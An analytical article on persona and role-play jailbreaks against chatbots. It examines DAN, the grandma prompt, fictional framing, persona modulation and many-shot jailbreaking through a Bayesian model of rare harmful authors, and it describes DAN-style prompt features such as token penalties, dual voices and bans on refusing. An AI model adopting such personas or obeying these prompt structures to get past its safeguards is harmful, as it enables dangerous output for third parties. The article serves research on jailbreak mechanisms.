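# Persona and role-play jailbreaks as conditioning on rare harmful authors

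## What persona jailbreaks are and what they are said to show

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce what its developers trained it to decline. Persona and role-play jailbreaks do this by asking the chatbot to play a character or tell a story. They are written in ordinary sentences and require no programming or access to the model's inner workings, and the prompt often states the harmful request openly. Users began sharing them on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some researchers have since treated them as evidence that a program trained to imitate human writing has learned to imitate the worst human writers along with the rest, and that anyone with the right prompt can get it to write like one of them.

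### How a chatbot is made, and why it models writers

A chatbot runs on a language model, which uses the text so far to assign a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process to produce everything the chatbot writes.

Developers make such a model in two main stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human writing, such as books, news, computer code and arguments on web forums. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model, and it has no settled manner of its own. If it is given the first half of an argument, it will probably continue the argument. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a base model can still serve as a rough assistant if the developer lays out the input as a conversation between a user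 and an "Assistant" and lets the model fill in the Assistant's lines. One early version put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

In post-training, the second stage, developers make helpful behaviour the default by running the model through many such dialogues and adjusting it so that helpful, accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less probable. This training produces refusals, which are predicted text like any other. It makes a polite refusal the most likely continuation of a request for, say, bomb-making instructions, but it is not designed to delete whatever the model learned about bombs in pre-training.

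Role-play is relevant because predicting text well means working out who is writing it. Marks and colleagues use a short story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, and the belief is presumably rare in the training text, but the model has to guess what else such a believer would write.

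Andreas also built a toy version, an imaginary encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and carries no label. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. Taken together, the network's articles were inconsistent, but they matched the three types of author in roughly the original proportions, with 31% fitting the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first type, the network wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time.

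The experiment shows that author-modelling can arise from prediction alone, but it shows less about jailbreaks. No author in the encyclopedia was rare, since each kind supplied a third of the articles, and Andreas steered the model by changing the network's internal state directly, which a chat user cannot do. A 2017 experiment that Andreas recounts offers some support from real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Raising or lowering that activity changed the mood of the reviews the model wrote. Andreas acknowledges that real models infer their authors much less cleanly than the toy model does.

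Conditioning means changing a model's output probabilities by placing text before the output, as the rutabaga sentence does. A persona is a character, real or invented, whose way of writing and behaving the model reproduces. The Assistant persona is the helpful character that post-training makes the model's default.

### Four cases

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls the text around a harmful request a wrapper and divides it into a persona, a scenario, and a closing set of tasks, rules and output instructions. Actual prompts mix these parts in widely varying proportions. The popular names for these prompts tend to refer to the character, so it is easy to forget the instructions.

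The best-known persona jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The prompt tells ChatGPT to become another character and repeats that this character need not follow OpenAI's rules. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from public sources and traced the earliest DAN prompt to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023. Some later prompts describe a made-up privileged developer mode for the chatbot. Others set up two roles, one that gives the normal reply and one that always opposes it.

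In fictional framing, the user makes a harmful request as part of a story, scene or game, for example by asking for the answer as a narrative or by setting the request in an imaginary world. A vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), described a version that nests one imaginary scene inside another. It listed eight services as affected, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture.

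The grandma prompt asks a chatbot to speak as the user's dead grandmother, who knew how to make something dangerous. It was circulating by April 2023, when Kotaku ran *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* and an incident database logged a case on the chat platform Discord under the title *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (OECD, 2023). The persona may not be what makes this prompt work. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, class it as an emotional appeal, an ordinary persuasion technique, and distinguish it from prompts that build an imaginary scene or assign a role.

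Persona modulation assigns the model a specific character likely to go along with a harmful request. Unlike DAN, which is meant to work for any request, the character is chosen to suit the topic. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) give the example of using an aggressive propagandist to elicit misinformation. They had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts, across 43 categories of harm. Studies usually score such prompts by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader (a person or another model) marks as having produced the harmful content. The criteria for success differ between studies.

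### The amplification argument

Very few people would write out usable instructions for a weapon because a stranger asked. Call the ones who would, and whose writing found its way into the training text, rare harmful authors. If a model reproduced human writing in its natural proportions, their contribution would be about as rare in the output as it was in the text. The amplification argument denies that the proportions hold. Its parts come from several writers, and it can be put in four steps:

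1. The training text contains rare harmful authors, and the model learns to write like them.
2. A prompt can shift the model towards them.
3. Post-training lowers their weight without removing them.
4. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the condition, so rarity in the text does not limit frequency in the output.

The weight in step 3 is the prior weight, which is the share of a model's unprompted output that comes from a given kind of author. In step 4, users amplify that share. Suppose one writer in a million would provide what a user wants. A model that picked writers at random would provide it about once in a million requests. But the user can look for a prompt that singles out the writer he needs, send it as often as he likes, and post it on Reddit for others to use.

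Each of the first three steps can fail. In step 1, "write like them" might mean matching a harmful author's tone or having his knowledge, and a model could easily pick up the tone from a few specimens without the knowledge. Step 2 is safe as a general statement about language models, but it does not show that the prompts people actually use work by shifting the model towards harmful authors. A DAN prompt might succeed for some other reason. In step 3, a weight above zero may still be so small that no prompt of realistic length recovers it. How much text it takes to overcome a small weight is a question for probability theory.

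### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early statement of the view that a model performs many characters is *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, which the AI company Conjecture published in September 2022. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear in its output. A model trained purely to predict is not trained to favor any character's aims, so it can in principle simulate agents with any aims, including opposing ones in the same scene. Andreas's paper, published that December, makes a similar case in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and draws mostly optimistic conclusions about building better language systems.

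Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, turned this picture into a theory of jailbreaks. Nardo proposed that a chatbot starts each conversation as a mixture of characters, and that the prompt changes their weights roughly according to Bayes' rule. In this theory, a jailbreak increases the weight of a badly behaved character that was in the mixture from the start. Nardo thought most people misdescribe this as a user tricking a well-behaved character into misbehaving. He considered DAN the perfect inverse of the character OpenAI had trained.

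Nardo's essay also contains the most explicit defence of step 3. Nardo had in mind a form of post-training in which human raters score the replies. A bad character who is pretending to be good gives the same replies as a good one, gets the same scores, and so survives training. One reader objected that a character who acts helpful and then starts ranting about toaster ovens would also have scored well, yet nobody worries about that character. Equal scores do not show that the bad character has any appreciable weight. Nardo had also conjectured that a long enough conversation always ends with the model playing the bad character, but withdrew the claim that this was inevitable after other readers pointed out that every well-behaved reply is itself some evidence of a good character.

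Two months later, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave the idea its most careful philosophical form in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare a chatbot to the answerer in a game of twenty questions who never settles on an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the ones before. The model likewise maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, without committing to one, and each new line narrows or shifts that range. A user can therefore coax it, deliberately or not, into a part its designers did not intend. They accept that jailbreaks show the base model can support disagreeable characters, but they reject the popular claim that a jailbreak exposes the machine's true self, because on their view it has none. Since the paper is expressly about the base model, it supports steps 1 and 2 well but gives little support to step 3.

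In an account Anthropic published in February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah address post-training directly. Under their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over personas drawn from real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, with each training example counting as evidence about the Assistant's character. To predict what the chatbot will do, one asks what the Assistant would do. Post-training still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, so the text of a particular conversation can shift it again. Marks, Lindsey and Olah claim no originality for these ideas and name Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues among their predecessors.

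This fits step 3 well but does not establish it. A theory on which post-training reweights characters leaves open how much weight the bad ones keep. The proponents are also unsure how complete the theory is. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, raises the concern that longer and heavier post-training may make systems less persona-like, because models learn their personas in pre-training. Developers scaled up post-training considerably during 2025, so jailbreak results from the chatbots of 2023, which make up much of the evidence, may apply less to newer models.

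### Three things a prompt may do

"Shift the model towards a harmful author" is a loose phrase, and it runs together three operations that ought to come apart.

A prompt may supply text that a harmful author would write. For example, someone might give a base model the opening pages of an extremist's manifesto and let it continue. The most likely author of the next sentence is an extremist, so the model predicts text that an extremist would write.

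A jailbreak prompt may instead instruct the model to play a harmful person, such as an extremist. The text before the output is then a user's request, and most people who ask for an impression of an extremist are not extremists themselves. The output is therefore plausibly an impression, presumably performed by the Assistant if the model is a chatbot.

The prompt may instead ask an ordinary storyteller, such as a novelist or screenwriter, to depict a harmful person. The register (the style of a type of writing, such as a screenplay or diary) then changes a great deal, but the implied author is still harmless. Thriller writers, for example, give their villains menacing speeches but usually leave out chemistry that would work.

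All of these condition the model on something, as any text does, but only the manifesto conditions it on a harmful author in the strict sense. Some indirect evidence suggests that models are sensitive to the difference. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it express malicious wishes on unrelated topics. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not have this effect. Anthropic's summary compares a child who learns to bully with a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. These results are about training, and prompting could be different. Still, if a request changes what an action implies about the character during training, an instruction to play a villain is probably fairly weak evidence that a villain is writing.

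By this standard, none of the four famous cases is a clean example of what the amplification argument describes. DAN prompts and persona modulation are both instructions, though persona modulation includes a fuller character sketch. DAN is also an odd candidate for an author in the training text, because users invented him after ChatGPT's release and defined him by his contempt for its rules. In a post preserved by Know Your Meme, janus distinguished him from the base model on this ground. Fictional framing addresses a storyteller. The grandma prompt is part instruction and part story, and the grandmother is a kindly old woman. The many-shot jailbreak, which fills the prompt with sample dialogues where the Assistant complies with harmful requests, is a better fit. Marks and colleagues interpret these dialogues as giving the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.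 The author supplied by the prompt is still a compliant Assistant, though, rather than a rare human.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that once the model has written a few sentences in character, those sentences condition whatever follows. Within a paragraph or two, an instruction to play the propagandist can produce several lines of actual propaganda, and the model is then predicting from a harmful author's text. Shanahan and colleagues describe this sort of drift, in which the conversation gradually overwrites the role the designers wrote. So the distinction is sharpest at the first reply and blurs as the chat goes on.

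The reply holds only if the model starts playing the part. The wrapper's instructions may instead just make a refusal less probable, so that the Assistant still writes the answer from its general knowledge while presenting itself as the character. If so, removing the character and keeping the instructions should weaken the jailbreak only a little. If the jailbreak works because the model writes as a harmful author, removing that character should make it fail, and the answers should show his limitations as well as his willingness to answer.

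## The probability argument: how a prompt can make a rare author likely

The amplification argument holds only if a prompt can raise harmful authors from a tiny share of a model's output to most of it. Whether a prompt of ordinary length can do this depends on how small that share is and how much more likely a harmful author is than other authors to write that prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these two quantities.

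### The mixture model

Sort the writers a model can imitate into two groups, the rare harmful authors and everyone else. Let P₋(s) be the probability that the harmful group would produce a text s, and P₊(s) the probability that everyone else would. An unprompted model then produces s with probability

P(s) = αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)

where α is the prior weight of the harmful authors. The formula describes a program that picks a group once, at the start, and keeps to it for the whole text. This is why an opening carries information about what follows. If the program picked again at every sentence, a sinister first page would not make a sinister second page any more likely.

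When a user supplies a prompt s, the program has to continue a text without knowing which group its author belongs to. Bayes' rule gives the odds that he is one of the harmful ones:

odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Here α/(1 − α) is the odds before the prompt, and P₋(s)/P₊(s) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful author is to write the prompt than an ordinary one. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

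Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each sentence of the prompt adds its own amount of evidence. The usual unit is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and five nats multiply them by about 148.

Suppose harmful authors have a prior weight of one in a million and each sentence of the prompt provides five nats of evidence for them.

| Sentences in the prompt | Evidence (nats) | Odds of a harmful author | Probability |
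|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 to 6,700 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 15 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 20 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% |

The odds become even at 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. If harmful authors were a thousand times rarer, the odds would become even at 20.7 nats, less than a sentence and a half later. Rarity gives much less protection than one might expect because the evidence needed to overcome it grows only with its logarithm. By the same arithmetic, the 185-fold increase in harmful answers that Shah and colleagues report for persona modulation would take only five or six nats.

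The argument depends on the assumption that each sentence supplies five nats of evidence. A remark about the weather provides no evidence either way, and a sentence that ordinary writers are more likely to write lowers the odds of an extremist author. Harmless people also write requests to play an extremist, perhaps at about the same rate as extremists. If the rates are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and a hundred such sentences leave the odds at one in a million.

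The prompt also changes what each group would write next. If w(s) is the weight of the harmful group after the prompt, the model's continuation follows

P(next | s) = w(s)P₋(next | s) + (1 − w(s))P₊(next | s)

and a harmful answer can come from either term. A novelist or an obliging assistant belongs to the ordinary group, but might still write something dangerous if the prompt asks for it in the right way. So a successful jailbreak does not by itself show that w(s) has risen. It might only show that P₊ is less harmless than its name suggests. Much of the disagreement about persona jailbreaks comes down to which of these two things happens.

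### A theorem about prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture model into a theorem. They assume that every sentence has a true score for a given behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's score is the average over the sentences it would write next. Their Theorem 1 states that there is a prompt that brings the model's score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs no more than

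(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The symbols mean the following:

- α is the prior weight of the harmful part, which has to be above zero.
- β is a minimum amount of evidence per sentence. When the harmful part writes a text, each new sentence must on average carry more than β nats of evidence that the harmful part is the one writing, however long the text already is.
- γ is a negative number that describes how bad the harmful part is. Whatever the prompt, its average score is γ or worse.
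- ε is the remaining gap. A smaller ε means that the whole model behaves more nearly like its harmful part.
- log 4 is a constant.

In rough outline, the argument starts with texts of n sentences written by the harmful part. By the definition of β, these texts carry more than βn nats of evidence on average, so at least one must carry that much. When that text is the prompt, the ordinary part's weight falls to at most e^(−βn)/α. Since no score is above +1, a part with so little weight can hardly raise the model's average. The formula gives an n large enough to keep that increase below ε. With the worked example's numbers and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough.

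Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common precautions, in two cases with further assumptions. If the developer puts a prompt before the user's, the user needs additional text in proportion to the length of the developer's prompt. If the system generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the user needs a further (log n)/β sentences, which is about one and a half for a thousand answers and β = 5. In a conversation, the user also has to outweigh the model's replies, because a refusal is text that the ordinary part would produce and so is evidence for that part. Nardo's readers had already pointed this out.

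Nobody can isolate the harmful part of a language model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins in their experiments. They took Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had already post-trained, and trained a copy of it on statements that express the bad side of some behaviour, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration. The copy served as P₋ and the original as P₊. For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20 nats per sentence.

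They then had the copy write texts and prompted the original model with increasingly long excerpts from them. The original came to resemble the copy within a few sentences, and its share of well-behaved answers fell over a similar length. Using the first three sentences, they estimated that the two parts of the mixture would become equally likely after about three sentences. A standard developer's prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. During the transition, the model gave two distinct kinds of answer, one that showed the bad behaviour and one that tried to avoid it, as expected from a mixture.

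Across their experiments, Wolf and colleagues report values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. The prior weight would then lie between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion, and the odds would become even after one to six sentences. These figures are rough, because α comes from fitting a line to a quantity for which the theory gives only an upper bound, and the stand-in is a new model rather than a part of the original one. Disagreeable people are also far more common than one in 66 million. A weight that small, if it is real, reflects how strongly post-training suppressed disagreeableness, and is little evidence of how rare it was among the people who wrote the training text. The experiments also don't involve expertise, since a model needs no special knowledge to be rude.

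When they repeated the experiment on the base model, they found that β was about five times smaller than for the chat model, and they conjectured that post-training lowers α but raises β. This is plausible because a base model imitates all sorts of people, so one nasty sentence from it is unremarkable, whereas the Assistant persona almost never writes one, so such a sentence is strong evidence that somebody else is writing. If post-training reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a billion and raised β from 1 to 5, the harmful part would become a million times rarer, yet the number of sentences needed to reach even odds would fall from seven to about four. Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open, and later evidence on it, described below, is not very favourable.

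### How much the theorem covers

Splitting the distribution into two parts is a weak assumption, because any probability distribution over texts can be split this way, for example by grouping the texts by source. The substantive assumptions are the conditions on the harmful part.

One condition of the theorem is that the harmful part of the model has a weight above zero. A language model gives every string of words at least some minute probability, including every harmful sentence, but the theorem requires a part that keeps behaving badly after any prompt. The score that defines bad behaviour also applies only to the next sentence, while someone who wants usable instructions for a weapon needs many correct sentences in a row. If the training text never contained the correct procedure, the theorem may guarantee only an author who would gladly help but doesn't know how.

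The theorem also concerns text that the harmful part itself would write, such as an extremist's manifesto. The proof does not work for an instruction, such as a request to play an extremist. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, directly compared instructions with examples of a persona's answers on a harmless version of the problem. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whether it would say various statements, and counted how often its yes or no matched a given persona, over 99 personas. With no persona in the prompt, the answers matched 65.5% of the time. Telling the model to assume it had the persona reduced this to 53.9%, close to guessing. A one-sentence description of the persona, written by the model, raised it to 74.9%. Three example statements with the persona's answers, picked at random, gave 79.7%, and three examples chosen for their high likelihood ratio gave 88.1%.

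The mixture model predicts this ordering if examples count as evidence and a bare instruction does not. Picking examples by likelihood ratio worked best, which particularly supports the theory because Bayes' rule uses that ratio. Some of the gap could have other causes, however. Example answers also show the language model what the task is, and an instruction containing only a persona's name may have confused a small model from 2023. The experiment involved yes-or-no opinions, so the result may not carry over to prompts that ask a stronger model for a long answer in character.

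Theorem 1 proves that a suitable prompt exists, but someone still has to find it. Wolf and colleagues also show that most prompts drawn from the harmful part work if they are long enough. With their estimates for agreeableness, more than five sentences would be enough for nine prompts out of ten. Writing such prompts requires imitating the harmful part, which researchers can train a model to do. The users who passed DAN prompts around on Reddit had no such model, and their prompts do not read like anything a harmful expert would have written. The theorem therefore does not explain why those prompts worked, even if it is correct about the prompts it describes.

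### Why a faithful imitator is harmless on average

One objection to the amplification argument is that a perfect imitator of human beings should be no more dangerous than human beings. In the mixture model, this is true on average. If the openings s are sampled from the model itself, some raise the harmful authors' weight w(s) and others lower it, but the average is exactly α. If α is one in a million, openings that raise the weight to 99.8% can make up at most about one in a million of these samples.

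Conditioning therefore redistributes the probability of harmful text without increasing the total. Harmful continuations are concentrated after harmful openings, which are as rare as the authors who write them. The objection is right about the model but overlooks that users choose the prompts. A user can deliberately supply a one-in-a-million opening as often as they like, so its rarity doesn't limit how often the model receives it.

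Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee of the kind that would support the objection. Their imitator is a program that watches a demonstrator and keeps a list of hypotheses about how he behaves. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the program asks the demonstrator what to do. Their Theorem 5 shows that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound is loose, as it shrinks only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity.

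The guarantee has conditions that chatbots do not meet. The true demonstrator must be among the program's hypotheses, and the program must be able to ask for help, but an ordinary chatbot has no human author to consult mid-sentence. The main results also require a fair environment, one that reacts to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. Jailbreak users violate this condition because they know they are writing to a chatbot and write in ways they never would to a stranger.

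How a model responds to a jailbreak prompt also depends on whom it imitates. Pre-training teaches it to imitate many authors, and the opening of a text indicates which of them is likely to be writing. An accurate imitation therefore continues an extremist's manifesto in an extremist way. A model that imitated only one decent person would respond to a jailbreak prompt as that person would, presumably by declining or expressing concern.

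*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with some of the same authors, identifies a different weakness in imitation, which appears in situations the demonstrator has never faced. One demonstrator might always behave well, while another behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then changes completely. Their records are the same up to that event, so no amount of past data can distinguish them, and a Bayesian imitator has to keep some belief in both. The changeable demonstrator takes slightly longer to describe and so starts with a smaller weight, but that weight stays the same relative to the steady demonstrator's until the event happens.

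Their Theorem 1 shows how a reward-seeking program can exploit this, even when it is penalised for straying from the imitator. As soon as something simple and unprecedented happens, the program can do nearly anything that earns a high reward and incur only a small penalty, although the human demonstrators would never have done it. More data makes unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly. When the researchers tried a practical version with Mixtral, a base model, the reward-seeking program exploited the fact that the imitator does not readily rule out simple behaviours. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

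A DAN prompt in January 2023 was arguably an unprecedented situation, since no human author had ever received one. The model might have complied because nothing in its training settled how an assistant responds to such a prompt. The amplification argument does not anticipate this possibility, in which no rare harmful author is involved. The theorem concerns a program that searches for reward, but forum users also conduct a search when they keep the prompts that work and drop the rest.

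### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The probability argument assumes that a language model treats its prompt as evidence and weighs it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Researchers have studied this assumption in work on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. The results suggest that models are roughly Bayesian in some respects and clearly not in others.

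The evidence closest to jailbreaking comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which tested the attack with different numbers of sample dialogues. On Claude 2.0, a handful of dialogues had no effect, but a few hundred worked consistently. Other companies' models of the time showed the same trend. The improvement followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of dialogues helped by a predictable amount. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking*, notes that harmless tasks follow similar curves. The attack therefore seems to use the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples.

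Resistance falls more slowly under a power law than in the worked example. If every dialogue carried the same number of nats, the remaining resistance would shrink by a constant factor with each further dialogue once the odds had passed even. Under a power law, later dialogues contribute less and less. This makes sense, because the two-hundredth similar dialogue adds little information beyond the first hundred.

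Anil and colleagues also measured how the curve changed during post-training. The training made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not reduce how quickly examples took effect. In the mixture model's terms, it lowered α and left the evidence per example about the same. This supports the part of Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that concerns α, but gives no sign that β rises. The comparison is inexact because the steepness of a power law is not the same quantity as β, and because Anil and colleagues studied different models and behaviours.

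This result also calls for caution because the dialogues are evidence about what sort of assistant is answering, not about an expert in a particular crime. Someone who lacks dangerous knowledge cannot write demonstrations that contain it, so Anil and colleagues also tried dialogues on other topics. Dialogues about discrimination alone did not draw out deception, but a varied mix from every category except deception worked about as well as dialogues about deception. The success of the varied mix fits Marks and colleagues' reading, in which the model infers an assistant who complies with everything.

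Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted such data with a Bayesian curve that has separate terms for the prior weight of each task, the probability of each example under a task, and how efficiently the model learns from examples. They first tried it on small models trained on equal amounts of artificial text from five sources. The fitted prior weights were roughly equal, matching the training mix. When they fitted only the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

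Arora and colleagues then compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and the version that Meta had post-trained to follow instructions. The post-trained version started with lower prior weights on harmful behaviours, but enough examples still raised those weights to the maximum. This is probably the best direct evidence for step 3 of the amplification argument, that post-training lowers the weight of bad behaviour without removing it. The small models show that post-training can also change a model's knowledge. One common method mainly shifted the prior weights, but another, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also changed what the model knew about each source. Arora and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves knowledge intact because it uses so little computation compared with pre-training, though that proportion has changed since 2024.

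None of this proves that the models are Bayesian. Across seven post-trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve fitted about as well as three alternatives, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that the data are compatible with a Bayesian reading.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied a stricter test. Given fifty tosses of a biased coin, a model estimates the probability of heads on the next toss. It then generates another twenty-five tosses itself and estimates the probability again. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions with the same fifty tosses, the average second estimate should equal the first. This is called the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner must have it whenever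 the order of the data is irrelevant.

Most models passed the coin-toss test when they generated twenty-five further tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated a hundred. Nearly all the models failed when the test used numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test about patients' symptoms, which was written in ordinary words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that the tests used small artificial datasets, which differ greatly from a conversation with a persona.

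By the martingale property, an exactly Bayesian model's own lines in character cannot, on average, draw it further into the part, which is a problem for the argument that they do. The model's sentences may settle which character is speaking, but harmful authors that start with a weight of 10% would end up near 100% in about one conversation in ten and near zero in the other nine. If conversations systematically drift towards the villain, either the user is adding evidence at each turn or the model is departing from Bayes' rule. Falck and colleagues show that models do depart from it when they read their own output, but they do not show that the departure favours villains.

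Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on personas, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers from characters with traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, then asked whether it would say various other statements. With more examples, the probability of an in-character answer rose along an S-shaped curve, as in the worked example. Changing the model's internal state directly shifted the curve towards fewer or more examples, as changing the prior weight would. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the results on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

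In their formula, though, the evidence from N examples grows more slowly than N. Suppose it grows with the square root, so that four times as many sentences give twice the evidence. With five nats for the first sentence and a prior weight of one in a million, the odds become even after about eight sentences instead of three. At one in a billion, it takes about seventeen. A page of text can still make a rare author likely, but the user needs noticeably more sentences to overcome the author's rarity than the simple model predicts.

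Bigelow and colleagues measured whether a model answers yes or no in character, averaged over many prompts. A model can adopt a psychopath's answers to a questionnaire without acquiring anything else a psychopath might know. For the amplification argument, the exact form of the updating matters less than the finding that the models responded fairly predictably to evidence the prompts were designed to supply. Curve-fitting does little to show whether a typical persona jailbreak supplies such evidence.

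### What the argument predicts

If persona jailbreaks work by raising the weight of rare harmful authors, then four things should be true of them.

1. The harm should follow the character. A propagandist should be good for misinformation and not much use for chemistry, and a kindly grandmother should be a poor source of either. If almost any character works equally well for almost any request, the character's identity is not what matters. The same goes for the content of the answers, which should contain what such a person would know and also the mistakes he would make.

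2. Cues about the author should work better than other text of the same length. Taking out the character and leaving in the rules, the formatting demands and the instructions not to refuse should weaken the prompt a great deal. There is already some reason for doubt here, since Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that strings of near-gibberish, which no human author would write, can also sharply raise the rate of unsafe answers.

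3. More evidence should work better. A fuller portrait should beat a bare name, and text in the character's own voice should beat a description of him. The effect should follow the S-shaped curve, with little change at first and then a rapid one. Long prompts might also succeed just by being long, so a fair test has to compare them with equally long prompts that say nothing about the author.

4. Removing the author should work where blocking a prompt does not. Many different texts can carry the same evidence, so a developer who blocks one of them leaves the others available. Making the author a million times rarer helps only a little, because at five nats a sentence the user can make up the difference with three more sentences. Taking the harmful writing out of the training text, as data filtering attempts to do, should defeat every persona prompt that depended on it. But if the Assistant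 has been answering from general knowledge all along, persona prompts should go on working after the harmful authors are gone.

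## DAN and the grandma prompt in public use

In 2023, users tried out many DAN prompts and shared the ones they liked. Researchers then collected these prompts and combined them with forbidden questions to see which ones worked. Neither group set out to test whether the prompts worked because they invoked a harmful character, but several of the researchers' results are relevant to that question.

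### How DAN changed

CNBC reported in February 2023 that the original DAN prompt dated from December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. The Reddit post that Shen and colleagues traced is from 8 January, but they could easily have missed an earlier one because the jailbreaks they took from the main ChatGPT forum only begin in February.

OpenAI kept changing its models, and users responded with numbered versions of the prompt, reaching DAN 9.0 by early March 2023. They and the writers of related prompts made several kinds of addition:

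- Some versions gave the character a stock of points, deducted some for each refusal and returned some for each answer. In the version CNBC described, the character would die if the points ran out.
- Some prompts added a second voice alongside ChatGPT's usual one. The earliest of these in the collection also dates from 8 January.
- Longer prompts made false claims about the machine, such as that its knowledge was out of date or that it was running in a special mode.
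- Many prompts dictated the form of the answer. They banned refusals and told ChatGPT to make something up if it did not know.

Users mostly added rules and incentives to the prompt and said little about DAN himself. A criminal career or a chemistry degree would have been better evidence of what he knew and what he would be willing to share. Perhaps users had found that rules worked better, or perhaps they were just copying one another.

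*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared four of the numbered DAN versions by asking 40 forbidden questions five times each with every version. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. These figures somewhat overstate the prompts' effectiveness, because 50 of the 200 attempts concerned political campaigning or government decisions, which ChatGPT answered every time for every prompt in the study. Without those questions, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts (29%) and DAN 9.0 in all 150.

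Liu and colleagues think the older versions of DAN did worse than DAN 9.0 because OpenAI had noticed them and begun to block them. DAN 5.0 may have worked just as well when it was new, so DAN 9.0 was not necessarily a better design.

### Nearly everyone pretended

Liu and colleagues took their prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. They had 78 by 27 April 2023, and 76 of them (97%) relied on what they call pretending, which means changing the setting of the conversation while still asking for the same thing. Pretending covers imaginary experiments as well as characters, but judging by the number of trials they report, about 70 of the 78 prompts assigned ChatGPT a character.

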